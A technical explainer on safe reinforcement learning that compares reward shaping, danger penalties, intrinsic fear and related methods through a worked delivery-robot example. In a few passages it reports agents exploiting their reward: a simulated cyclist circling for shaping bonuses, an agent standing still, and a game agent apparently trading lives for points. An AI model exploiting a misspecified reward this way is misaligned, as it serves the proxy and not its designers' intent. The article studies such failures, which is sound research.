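# Safe reinforcement learning without changing the task reward, banning exploration or relying on domain knowledge

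## How reinforcement learning meets danger, and three demands on making it safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari video games and the board game Go, and have tried it on robots, dialogue systems, energy management and self-driving cars. An error in a game lowers the score, but a car or robot that is still learning can injure someone or wreck itself. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train an agent when some errors are too harmful to allow.

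### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent observes a state, which is a description of its situation, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number determined by a function that a designer has written. The task reward is what this function gives for progress on the task, before anyone adds a term for safety. Learning means improving the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

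A single reward is a poor guide, since an action that pays well now may lead somewhere bad. The agent therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode or a lifetime, usually with later rewards discounted. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review that connects the engineering work with neuroscience, write the return from time t as

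G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. Because chance affects what happens, the usual objective is the expected return, an average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the probabilities at the start and has to learn from experience.

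Take a delivery robot that can reach its customer by two paths. The short path is worth 10 if the robot survives and 0 if it crashes, and the chance of a crash is 10%. The long path is worth 8 and holds no danger. Each trip is an episode of its own, and after a crash a replacement robot makes the next trip. The expected returns are then

short path: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
long path: 8

so the task reward alone favours the dangerous path. A robot that learns perfectly will take it on every trip and crash about once in ten. Nothing has gone wrong with the learning. The short path would remain the better choice, by this measure, at any crash probability below 20%.

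*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a small MDP, published by Matthias Heger in 1994, in which ranking policies by expected return favors the riskier one. That policy has an expected return of 311, compared with 310 for the other (plus the same small discounted term for both), but it earns only 44 on a bad run, while the other never earns less than 310.

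### Why the agent has to take risks to learn

Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on present knowledge, in order to learn what they lead to. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, makes the need for it plain. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects that estimate:

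Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. The rule updates only the estimate for the action the agent took. Suppose the robot starts with both paths at 0 and happens to take the long one. That estimate rises above 0, and a robot that always picks the highest estimate will keep earning 8 a trip and never learn that the other path earns 9. The common remedy, known as ε-greedy, is to have the agent pick a random action on a small fraction ε of its steps.

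Most exploration methods of this kind are, in García and Fernández's words, "blind to the risk of actions". A random choice is as likely to crash a helicopter as to teach it something about hovering. Early trials also don't always reveal a danger. A robot that takes the short path six times has a 53% chance of never crashing.

In this literature, a catastrophe is an outcome the designer wants never or almost never to happen, during training as well as after it. It differs in kind from a low score, which averages out. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* notes that conventional methods combine punishment and reward into one signal, so later gains can make up for early losses. This is harmless when only points are at stake, but punctual deliveries can't make up for an injured pedestrian.

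Some catastrophes also end the learning itself, as Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, and Mahajan and Seymour point out. In the delivery robot example, the short path wins only because somebody else pays for a new robot after each crash. Without a replacement, a robot that kept to the short path would complete nine deliveries on average before crashing, for a total of 90, and then earn nothing. The long path overtakes that total on the twelfth trip.

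An agent that learns only from punishment has to take a harmful action before it can learn to avoid it. *Trial without Error (2017)* compared an agent whose human overseer blocked catastrophic actions with one that only received a large negative reward for them. The unblocked agent could not reach zero catastrophes for this reason. The punishment may also have to be repeated. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) found that agents built on neural networks drift back to catastrophes they had learned to avoid, once those events have dropped out of the stored experience on which the network trains. They give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it should not.

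### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández sorted the remedies into two classes. Researchers still organise the field this way, as Mahajan and Seymour do in their October 2026 review.

Some methods change what the agent optimises. The agent may maximise the worst possible return instead of the average, as Heger proposed. It may weigh the return against a measure of risk, such as the return's variance or the probability of entering an error state. Or it may maximise the return subject to a limit on some other quantity, as in a constrained MDP.

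Other methods leave the objective alone and change how the agent gathers experience. Most use outside knowledge, with a person giving the agent a head start, demonstrations to copy, or a teacher who advises it along the way. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, for instance, began with a population of neural networks that included copies of error-free teachers. Later work added shields, which replace an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. García and Fernández also list a much smaller group of methods that use a measure of risk, and no outside knowledge, to determine how likely the agent is to try each action.

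An agent with a different objective will also explore differently, so, as García and Fernández concede, the class of methods that change exploration strictly speaking contains the class that changes the objective. They separate the two by whether the objective includes some form of risk. Mahajan and Seymour instead describe a spectrum. At one end the agent solves an approximate problem correctly, and at the other it finds an approximate solution to the correct problem. The delivery robot illustrates the first end. Judged by worst cases, the short path is worth 0 and the long path 8, so the robot takes the long one. That choice correctly solves the worst-case problem, which is different from the problem the designer's reward function defined.

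### The three demands

Every remedy in this division changes the objective, narrows the range of experience, or relies on a person who already knows where the dangers are. One can ask for a method that does none of these, and this request can be stated precisely as three demands.

1. *Leave the task reward unchanged.* At every step the agent learns from exactly the number that the designer's reward function pays, with nothing added or subtracted for the sake of safety.
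2. *Do not forbid exploration outright.* The method may limit or block particular exploratory actions, but throughout training the agent can still try some actions whose consequences it does not yet know.
3. *Do not rely on hand-specified domain knowledge.* Nobody has to supply safety rules, a model of the dynamics or a list of unsafe states for the particular environment.

No single paper appears to state all three demands together, so they are best understood as drawn from several. The closest to a common source is a short passage in which Lipton and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier safety research. They object that perturbing the reward function, though it needs little foreknowledge, "fundamentally changes the objective globally", while methods built on expert knowledge "may presume an unreasonable level of foreknowledge". A little earlier, they remark that confining the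 agent to a known set of safe policies seems infeasible in any reasonably complex environment. This is close to the demand about exploration, though they do not present it as a demand. Their own method, intrinsic fear, does not meet the standard their criticism implies. It learns a penalty for states that seem likely to lead to catastrophe, which they acknowledge perturbs the reward, and it needs a way to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened.

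Other papers make these demands one at a time, usually as a selling point. One practical reason to leave the reward alone is that it is hard to balance. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, observe that a robot with a low penalty for collisions moves recklessly, while a high penalty can discourage it from exploring. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, describe a case in which the best path is safe but runs beside a volcanic crater, and a few punished falls may drive the robot to take a needlessly long detour. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) promotes a scheme that blocks catastrophic actions "while preserving the optimal policy". However, the blocked agent still receives an extremely negative reward, so the scheme preserves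 the best policy but changes the reward.

*ROSARL (2023)* argues against this demand on the grounds that a separate measure of harm can be as hard to specify as a reward, so designers would do better to improve the reward function they have. It proposes working out the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy as unlikely as possible to reach an unsafe state.

The reason not to ban exploration is that agents often find their best policies by exploring. *Safe-Support Q-Learning (2026)* warns that restricting agents to a safe subset of states may limit their performance, though its own method does this. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, want the agent to avoid catastrophic regions "while still enabling trial and error learning". *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery (2023)* describes giving the agent more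 room to explore, with no loss of safety, as an advance over an earlier method.

Domain knowledge is often specific to one task and not always available, according to the survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)*. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, say that manual safety specifications "cannot scale" to messy, open-ended settings. They point out that anyone can see that a walking robot has fallen over, but it is hard to write down beforehand all the conditions that lead to a fall. Their demand to do without such specifications excludes a good deal of respectable work. *Don't do it (2022)* keeps agents from unsafe actions with symbolic rules that people wrote for each domain, including a toy road crossing and four Atari games. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning (2014)* needs a safe, if mediocre, policy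 before learning begins. Giving up prior knowledge also means giving up what the 2021 survey calls arguably the most effective way to explore safely.

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) is perhaps the single paper that comes closest to aiming for all three demands at once. Its starting point is that designers do not always know in advance which states and actions lead to danger. One network learns the task, and a second, the "instinct", can override its actions but must not be so restrictive that the first can no longer learn. However, the instinct must first be trained on a task where collisions do not matter.

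The three demands rule out the quickest fixes for the delivery robot. The designer cannot lower the reward for a crash from 0 to a negative number, close the short path, or give the robot a map that marks the dangerous stretch. The task reward is still 9 for the short path and 8 for the long one. A method that meets all three demands must keep the robot from crashing despite this, even before it has experienced a crash.

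## What it means to leave the task reward unchanged

Many methods said to respect the task reward meet a weaker requirement than leaving it unchanged, and papers often conflate the different claims. This section distinguishes four claims, using J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the task reward.

1. *Unedited reward.* The agent receives the task reward at every step, with nothing added or subtracted.
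2. *Same optimal policies.* The agent may receive a different reward, but the policies that maximise its expected return are exactly the ones that maximise J.
3. *Bounded loss.* The agent learns a policy π with J(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε, where π* is the best policy for the task reward and ε is a stated amount.
4. *Best safe return.* The agent learns a safe policy, and no other safe policy has a higher J.

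Only the first claim takes the demand literally. It fixes the reward used in training but not the policy that results. The claims can lead to different choices for the delivery robot, whose short path is worth 9 with a 10% chance of a crash and whose long path is worth 8 with none. If the optimal policies stay the same, the short path stays best. If "safe" means never crashing, the best safe return is 8, from the long path. A bounded loss with ε = 1 allows either path. A robot that trains on the unedited reward will take the short path unless some other mechanism blocks it, in which case it will take the long one.

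The safety gap is the difference between J(π*) and the best safe return, which is 1 here. Every safe policy loses at least that much, so a guarantee of bounded loss with ε below the gap excludes them all. A larger ε allows safe policies but doesn't ensure safety, because the short path loses nothing and so satisfies any bound. The gap also depends on the safety standard. If the designer tolerates a crash on 5% of trips, the robot can take the short path every other time and average 8.5, which reduces the gap to 0.5. Lipton and colleagues' return bound for intrinsic fear is a claim of bounded loss, while the optimality theorem for safety filters concerns the best safe return.

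### Potential-based shaping

The claim about optimal policies has the most developed theory, which began as an attempt to speed up learning. Reward shaping adds an extra reward F to guide an agent whose task reward comes late or rarely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Careless additions to the reward can change which behaviour is optimal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then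 earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 each time it repeats the pair, which it can do for ever.

The remedy is to charge for the way back. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and the shaping term for a move from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that an agent trained on the task reward plus this term has the same optimal policies as an agent trained on the task reward alone. The proof needs only addition. Over the first three steps of an episode, with the usual discounting, the agent collects

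step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. After T steps all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, the first term goes to 0, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task does end, the designer sets the potential of the final states to 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

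Suppose the designer of the delivery robot tries to use this to discourage the short path. Let γ be 1, give the state of being on the short path a potential of −50, and give every other state 0. The robot loses 50 on entering and regains it on leaving:

short path with delivery (90%): −50 + 10 + 50 = 10
short path with crash (10%): −50 + 0 + 50 = 0
expected return of the short path: 9
expected return of the long path: 8

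The robot gets the refund even when it crashes. The designer could withhold it by giving the crashed state a potential of −50 too. The short path would then be worth −50 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 4, and the robot would take the long one. But an ordinary penalty of 50 for crashing would give the same value, 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Potential-based shaping differs from a penalty because it requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends. In a review of shaping methods, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) credits Marek Grześ with showing in 2017 that breaking this condition changes the solution the learner settles on. When a program learns the potential, the designer has to impose the condition explicitly.

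Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people often overstate. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any change that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. This matters to a designer who does not know how the environment behaves. A crash penalty of 5 is not potential-based, but it does not change which path the delivery robot prefers, since the short path is still worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. If the chance of a crash rises to 15%, the same penalty reverses the preference, because the short path is worth 8.5 by the task reward but only 7.75 after the penalty.

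For a single known environment, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found the exact set of harmless changes, which is wider. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

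with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Ψ acts as the new measure of how good each state is, and the condition amounts to saying that the old best actions, and no others, achieve it. This leaves a lot of room. The designer could pay 15 for a delivery by the short path and −45 for a crash, and the average would still be 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 45 = 9. A robot that maximises expected return would go on taking the short path, in spite of a heavy punishment for crashing.

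### Why preserving the best policy cannot make it safe

Shaping of this kind leaves the task's optimal policies unchanged, so if an optimal policy is unsafe, adding warnings through shaping will not stop it from being optimal. This limits its use for safety, even though it may seem an attractive way to add warnings without distorting the task.

1. Every policy that maximises the task return is unsafe.
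2. The method changes the reward and nothing else, and the change leaves the set of optimal policies as it was.
3. The agent learns a policy that is optimal for the reward it receives.

The agent therefore learns an unsafe policy. The argument doesn't depend on potentials, so it applies to every reward change that preserves the optimal policies. Better learning algorithms don't help, because they only make the third premise more accurate.

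The first premise is false in some environments. If nobody replaces a crashed robot and the robot must take the same path on every trip, the long, safe path gives the higher expected task return over any working life of four or more trips. Preserving the optimal policies is then compatible with safety, and only crashes during training remain a concern.

Ties are another exception. At a crash probability of exactly 20%, both paths are worth 8 and both are optimal. A change to the reward that preserves the whole set of optimal policies leaves both optimal. But a designer could require only that every policy optimal under the new reward was also optimal under the old one. Any penalty for crashing, however small, then makes the long path the better choice without reducing task return. Ties should be common in tasks that give a fixed, undiscounted reward for reaching a goal by any route. In other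 tasks, a small change in the crash probability can break them. At 19%, the short path is worth 8.1, and any penalty large enough to move the robot off it changes which policy is optimal.

The third premise needs the closest look because shaping does affect what happens before the learner reaches the optimum. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. A Q-learner that starts with every estimate at 0 and receives the shaping term makes the same updates as one that receives the plain task reward but starts each estimate Q(s, a) at Φ(s). The two sets of estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so a greedy or ε-greedy learner makes the same choices in either case. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that this carries over to neural networks, or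 to ways of choosing actions that depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

A potential of −50 on the short path is therefore a pessimistic first guess, which experience corrects. Suppose the robot learns with η = 1 and tries the short path on its first trip. It loses 50 on entering, and because its estimates don't yet include the refund, its estimate for choosing that path drops to −50. It then delivers the parcel, receives 10 + 50, and raises its estimate for being on the path to 60. The next time it enters, it will revise its estimate for choosing the path to −50 + 60 = 10, which is higher than its estimate for the long path. But until then it will enter only by random choice, which happens on about one trip in twenty with ε at 0.1 and two paths.

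So the shaping postpones crashes, which has some value. It can prevent them permanently if the robot stops exploring before it learns that a later reward cancels the penalty. But the robot is then safe only because it never found the policy that the shaping was designed to preserve. The designer also had to know beforehand that the short path was dangerous.

In practice, the effect on learning is hard to predict. In theory, adding a constant to the whole potential makes no difference. But in 2025 experiments reviewed by Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found that it measurably changed how well shaping worked with deep neural networks.

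### Shaping terms that change or depend on the action

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential that depends only on the state. Later researchers have relaxed both conditions, mostly to use advice or encourage exploration. The argument above also applies to any of their methods that preserve the optimal policies, but some turned out not to preserve them.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can change during training without changing which policy is best. The shaping term becomes γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s), with each state's potential taken when the agent is there, and the sum cancels as before. Many agents, however, store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma describes how this can go wrong if the program recomputes the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left. Suppose the short path's potential falls from −50 to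 −70 after the robot's trip. The program then subtracts 70 when the robot enters the path and adds back only 50 when it leaves, so the path appears to be worth 9 − 20 = −11 and the guarantee no longer holds. Recomputing both values with the same potential avoids the mismatch, but the agent then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential is revised.

In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method that turns any advice into a potential. The agent learns this potential as it goes, and it depends on the action as well as the state. They claimed that the method would leave the optimal policy unchanged as long as the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues showed that this was wrong in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). At time t, the shaping lowers the value of action a in state s by the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), not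 the initial one. Since that amount differs from action to action, it can change which action looks best. Starting at zero removes this problem only for the first state and action the agent meets.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser who gave the agent 1 for each move away from it. Over 50 runs the agent failed to converge on the optimal route, and more exploration did not help. When they added the current potential back as the agent chose each action, it found the route despite the bad advice. But with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The flaw could have given a safety warning about the short path a lasting effect, which the correction would remove.

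Recent work has concentrated on intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses can change the optimal policy, because the agent may earn more by collecting them than by doing its task. One fix gives the agent its bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all on the last step, scaled up to offset the discounting. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this fix on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. With episodes of up to 4,500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the scaling factor reaches about 10¹⁹. The agent almost immediately learned to stand still, and it never scored.

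Their own method, ADOPS, intervenes only when a bonus would change which actions the agent prefers. The agent keeps separate estimates for the two kinds of reward. Let V_E be the task return it expects from its current policy and Q_E the task return if it first takes the action in question, and let V_I be the return it expects from the shaping reward F. For an action at least as good for the task as the current policy, ADOPS adds to F the correction

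max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F)

and a mirror-image rule lowers the shaping reward of any action that is worse for the task. Unlike potential-based shaping, this lets the total shaping reward depend on what the agent does. Forbes and colleagues prove that it preserves the optimal policies, on the assumption that training never settles on a policy that a change to one action in one state would clearly improve. All three versions they tested beat the earlier policy-preserving methods on Montezuma's Revenge, and one that phases the correction in gradually also beat the plain exploration bonus.

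Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets a danger penalty of 50 for choosing the short path and passes it through ADOPS. Each trip is treated as a single step, so V_I(s′) is 0. For a robot that currently takes the long path, V_E is 8, Q_E for the short path is 9 and V_I is 0, so the correction is 8 − 9 + 0 − 0 + 50 = 49. This reduces the penalty from 50 to 1, which makes both paths worth 8. Once the robot switches to the short path, the mirror-image rule keeps the value of the long path slightly lower. ADOPS has worked as Forbes and colleagues intended, but the danger penalty no longer makes the long path the better choice.

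Some guarantees hold only in the long run. In 2025 work that Bahrpeyma reviews, Lidayan and colleagues studied potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, then for any ε the agent's task return eventually stays within ε of the best. The bound on the lost return therefore shrinks towards zero. Once it is smaller than the return an agent must give up to be safe, the agent can no longer be following a safe policy.

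### Changing the choice of action, or accepting a lower return

The second premise leaves a way out. A method can leave the reward alone and act on the choice of action. Behboudian and colleagues propose one, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), as their alternative to the faulty method. The agent learns Q(s, a) from the unedited task reward and, separately, a value A(s, a) from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

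Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 before training ends. In their experiments the agent found the optimal policy under bad advice and learned faster under good advice.

PIES strictly satisfies the first demand, but it doesn't make the delivery robot safe. Suppose the advice assigns −50 to the short path and 0 to the long path. Once the robot's estimates are accurate, it avoids the short path as long as 9 − 50ξ is below 8, or ξ is above 0.02. If ξ falls by 1/200 after each trip, one of the rates Behboudian and colleagues used, the robot stays on the long path for nearly two hundred trips and then starts crashing. If the designer stopped the decay at 0.1, the robot would stay on the long path permanently while still learning from the unedited reward, but it would always earn 8 instead of 9. Influencing the agent's choice of action can keep it safe only if the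 influence lasts, and then the agent no longer follows the policy that earns the most task reward.

If we accept that loss, we aim for the best safe return, and potential-based shaping becomes useful again. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) considers a cart that balances a pole and has to pass under a hanging obstacle, which it can do only by letting the pole tip. Berducci and Grosu keep safety out of the reward. Each violation has a cost of 1, and the designer limits the expected total cost. The task reward is 1 when the cart is at the target, and a potential built from the target and comfort requirements guides the cart there. Berducci and Grosu state that the optimal policy with shaping is also optimal without it, under the same safety limits.

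Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it also preserves the ranking among the safe policies. Other changes that keep the optimal policy may not. For example, the delivery robot might have a third path that is as safe as the long one but worth only 7. If we add 1.5 to that path's reward, the short path is still best at 9, so the optimal policy has not changed. But the third path now appears to be worth 8.5, so a robot that has to stay safe will choose it over the long path and earn 7 instead of 8.

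## Adding penalties for danger to the reward

A penalty is an amount subtracted from the task reward for dangerous states or actions. This violates the requirement to leave the task reward unchanged. But unlike potential-based shaping, a penalty can stop an unsafe policy from being the best one. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty.

### How large a fixed penalty has to be

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot subtracts λ for every crash. The short path is then worth

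0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 − λ) = 9 − 0.1λ

The long path is still worth 8, so λ must exceed 10 before the robot changes its route. With a smaller penalty, a fully trained robot still takes the short path on every trip.

The threshold depends on how likely a crash is. If the probability is q, the short path is worth 10(1 − q) − qλ, which falls below 8 when

λ > 2/q − 10

This gives a threshold of 10 for a crash probability of 10%, 190 for 1% and 1,990 for 0.1%. The rarer the crash, the larger the penalty needed to keep the robot from risking it. A designer can work out the threshold only by knowing q, which is domain knowledge.

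A designer who does not know q might choose a very large penalty, but this can stop the robot from making deliveries if every path carries some risk. Suppose the long path has a crash probability of 0.5%, and the robot can also stay in the depot and earn 0. The long path is now worth 7.96 − 0.005λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 1,592, so with a penalty of 2,000 the robot stays in the depot.

Even a penalty below that point can slow learning badly. With λ at 1,000, the long path is worth 2.96 and is still the best choice. But suppose the robot has estimated the path's value at 8 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. One crash there drops the estimate to about −93. The depot now has the higher estimate, and it takes about 25 safe trips on the long path to reverse that. If the robot picks one of its three options at random on a tenth of its turns, those 25 trips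 will take about 750 turns.

Theoretical results are more favourable to large penalties when the system is deterministic. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study such systems and define the safe set as the states from which the agent can still avoid catastrophe for ever if it acts well. They prove that some finite penalty, and any larger one, always makes every optimal policy stay in the safe set and earn as much task reward as any policy that stays there, even though the penalty changes the reward. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that an arbitrarily large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems when a program has to approximate the solution.

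An explicit threshold is possible if one knows how far ahead disaster can be sealed. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. It has not hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent it. Suppose that after any such mistake the violation follows within H steps, and that from then on the agent receives −C at every step for ever. The most it can earn after the mistake is the highest reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by −C. The least it can earn by staying safe is the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. Safety is the better choice whenever

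[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and H at 10, C has to exceed about 0.11 a step, for a discounted total of about 10.6. If H is 100, the total rises to about 173. The derivation assumes that a mistake always leads to a violation, so it does not cover the delivery robot, which usually takes the short path without a violation.

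Thomas and colleagues built this penalty into an algorithm called SMBPO. The engineer lists the states that count as violations, but not the states that lead to them. The agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to look ten steps ahead, so it can incur penalties for predicted violations as well as real ones. On four simulated robots, SMBPO earned returns comparable to those of several methods without such a model, with far fewer violations. However, the safety proof doesn't cover the version tested in these experiments. The proof requires the agent to assume the worst outcome possible under its model, but the tested agent used the average because assuming the worst gave poorer results, probably by making the agent too cautious to explore.

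### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues propose a method, intrinsic fear, that doesn't require the designer to list anything in advance. It needs only a failure signal from the environment, which indicates whether a catastrophe has just occurred. The agent uses one network to learn Q-values for the task and a second, the fear model F, to give every state a score between 0 and 1.

1. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius.
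2. After every step, the program trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with danger states labelled 1 and safe states labelled 0.
3. The program then trains the Q-network towards an altered target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The last term is the only change from ordinary Q-learning. The weight λ, called the fear factor, rises from 0 to its full value early in training.

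The danger buffer is meant to prevent the forgetting described earlier. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep every danger state, and these states always make up half of the fear model's training data. As a side effect, the scores overstate the risk. A state that leads to catastrophe one time in ten can score well above 0.1, because danger states are more common in the training data than in the program's experience.

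Since the method alters the reward, Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on what this can cost. Let J(π) here be the average task reward per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose an optimal policy π* for the task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, and let π̃ be a policy that is optimal once the fear penalty applies. Then

J(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε

This follows from comparing the two policies under the penalised reward. The penalty is at most λ in each danger state, so the policy π* averages at least J(π*) − λε. The policy π̃ maximises the penalised reward, so it averages at least that much too. Its task reward is at least as high as its penalised reward, because the penalty only subtracts. The argument assumes an accurate fear model that scores 0 outside the danger zone. With λ at 0.5 and an optimal policy that is in danger 2% of the time, the agent loses at most 0.01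 per step.

The bound is useless for the delivery robot. The best policy for the task takes the short path on every trip, and the short path is the danger zone, so ε is 1. Dividing the rewards by 10 to fit the theorem gives the short and long paths rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The theorem then guarantees a reward of at least 0.9 − λ. If λ is 0.9 or more, even a robot that never leaves the depot meets that guarantee.

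Lipton and colleagues exclude such cases by defining danger states as ones an optimal policy rarely or never visits. This leaves only environments where the task reward and safety hardly conflict. The theorem also limits only the loss of reward, not the number of catastrophes.

A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model and shows that the resulting loss shrinks as the number of training examples grows. But the constant in the proof is 3,200, so for a model with a VC dimension (a measure of a classifier's complexity) of 1,000, the bound on the error rate drops below 1 only after more than 3.2 million examples.

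The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In Adventure Seeker, a toy problem that Lipton and colleagues designed, a player moves left or right on a hill whose height rises from 0 to 1. The reward each turn is the player's current height, and going over either edge is fatal. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began always moving right, towards the higher rewards and the cliff. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. At that fear factor, the bound on lost reward would guarantee nothing for any optimal policy that spends more than 2.5% of its time in danger.

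In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. When Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20, agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN. Replaying catastrophes more often to a plain DQN to prevent forgetting did not help.

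They also tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe and setting the fear factor at 0.5. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. In Asteroids, it scored more and died less than the plain DQN. In Seaquest, it scored more but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy in which losing lives is worth the points gained. A finite penalty allows this whenever the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

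### One penalty for every task reward

The thresholds so far depend on the task reward. If the designer later raises the reward for fast deliveries, the existing penalty may be too small. *ROSARL* therefore looks for a penalty that works for any task reward between known limits R_min and R_max. The 2023 version derives this penalty from two properties of the environment.

- *Controllability, C,* is the smallest difference, other than zero, that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely.
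- *Diameter, D,* is the longest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that do eventually finish.

The agent then receives the following in place of its usual reward when it reaches an unsafe state:

(R_min − R_max) · D / C

The product (R_max − R_min) · D is roughly the largest possible difference in task reward between two policies. Dividing by C accounts for cases where the higher-reward policy raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly, so the penalty rarely applies and has to be larger.

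For the delivery robot, rewards run from 0 to 10. D is 1, because each trip counts as a single step, and C is 0.1, because the two paths end safely with probabilities 0.9 and 1. The formula gives −100. Under the robot's actual task reward, any crash penalty below −10 is enough. Part of the difference arises because the formula has to cover every other task reward in the range too. In the worst case, the reward for a delivery is 10 on the short path and 0 on the long path, and the crash penalty must then be below −90 to make the long path the better choice.

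The main theorem in the 2023 version states that any reward for unsafe states below the formula's value makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards, and that any reward above that value makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. The first half holds for the delivery robot, but the second does not. A crash reward of −50 is above the formula's value, yet it makes the robot take the long path. The weaker claim that any penalty milder than −100 fails for at least one task reward is also false here. With a crash reward of −95, the short path is worth at most 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, and the long path is always worth more.

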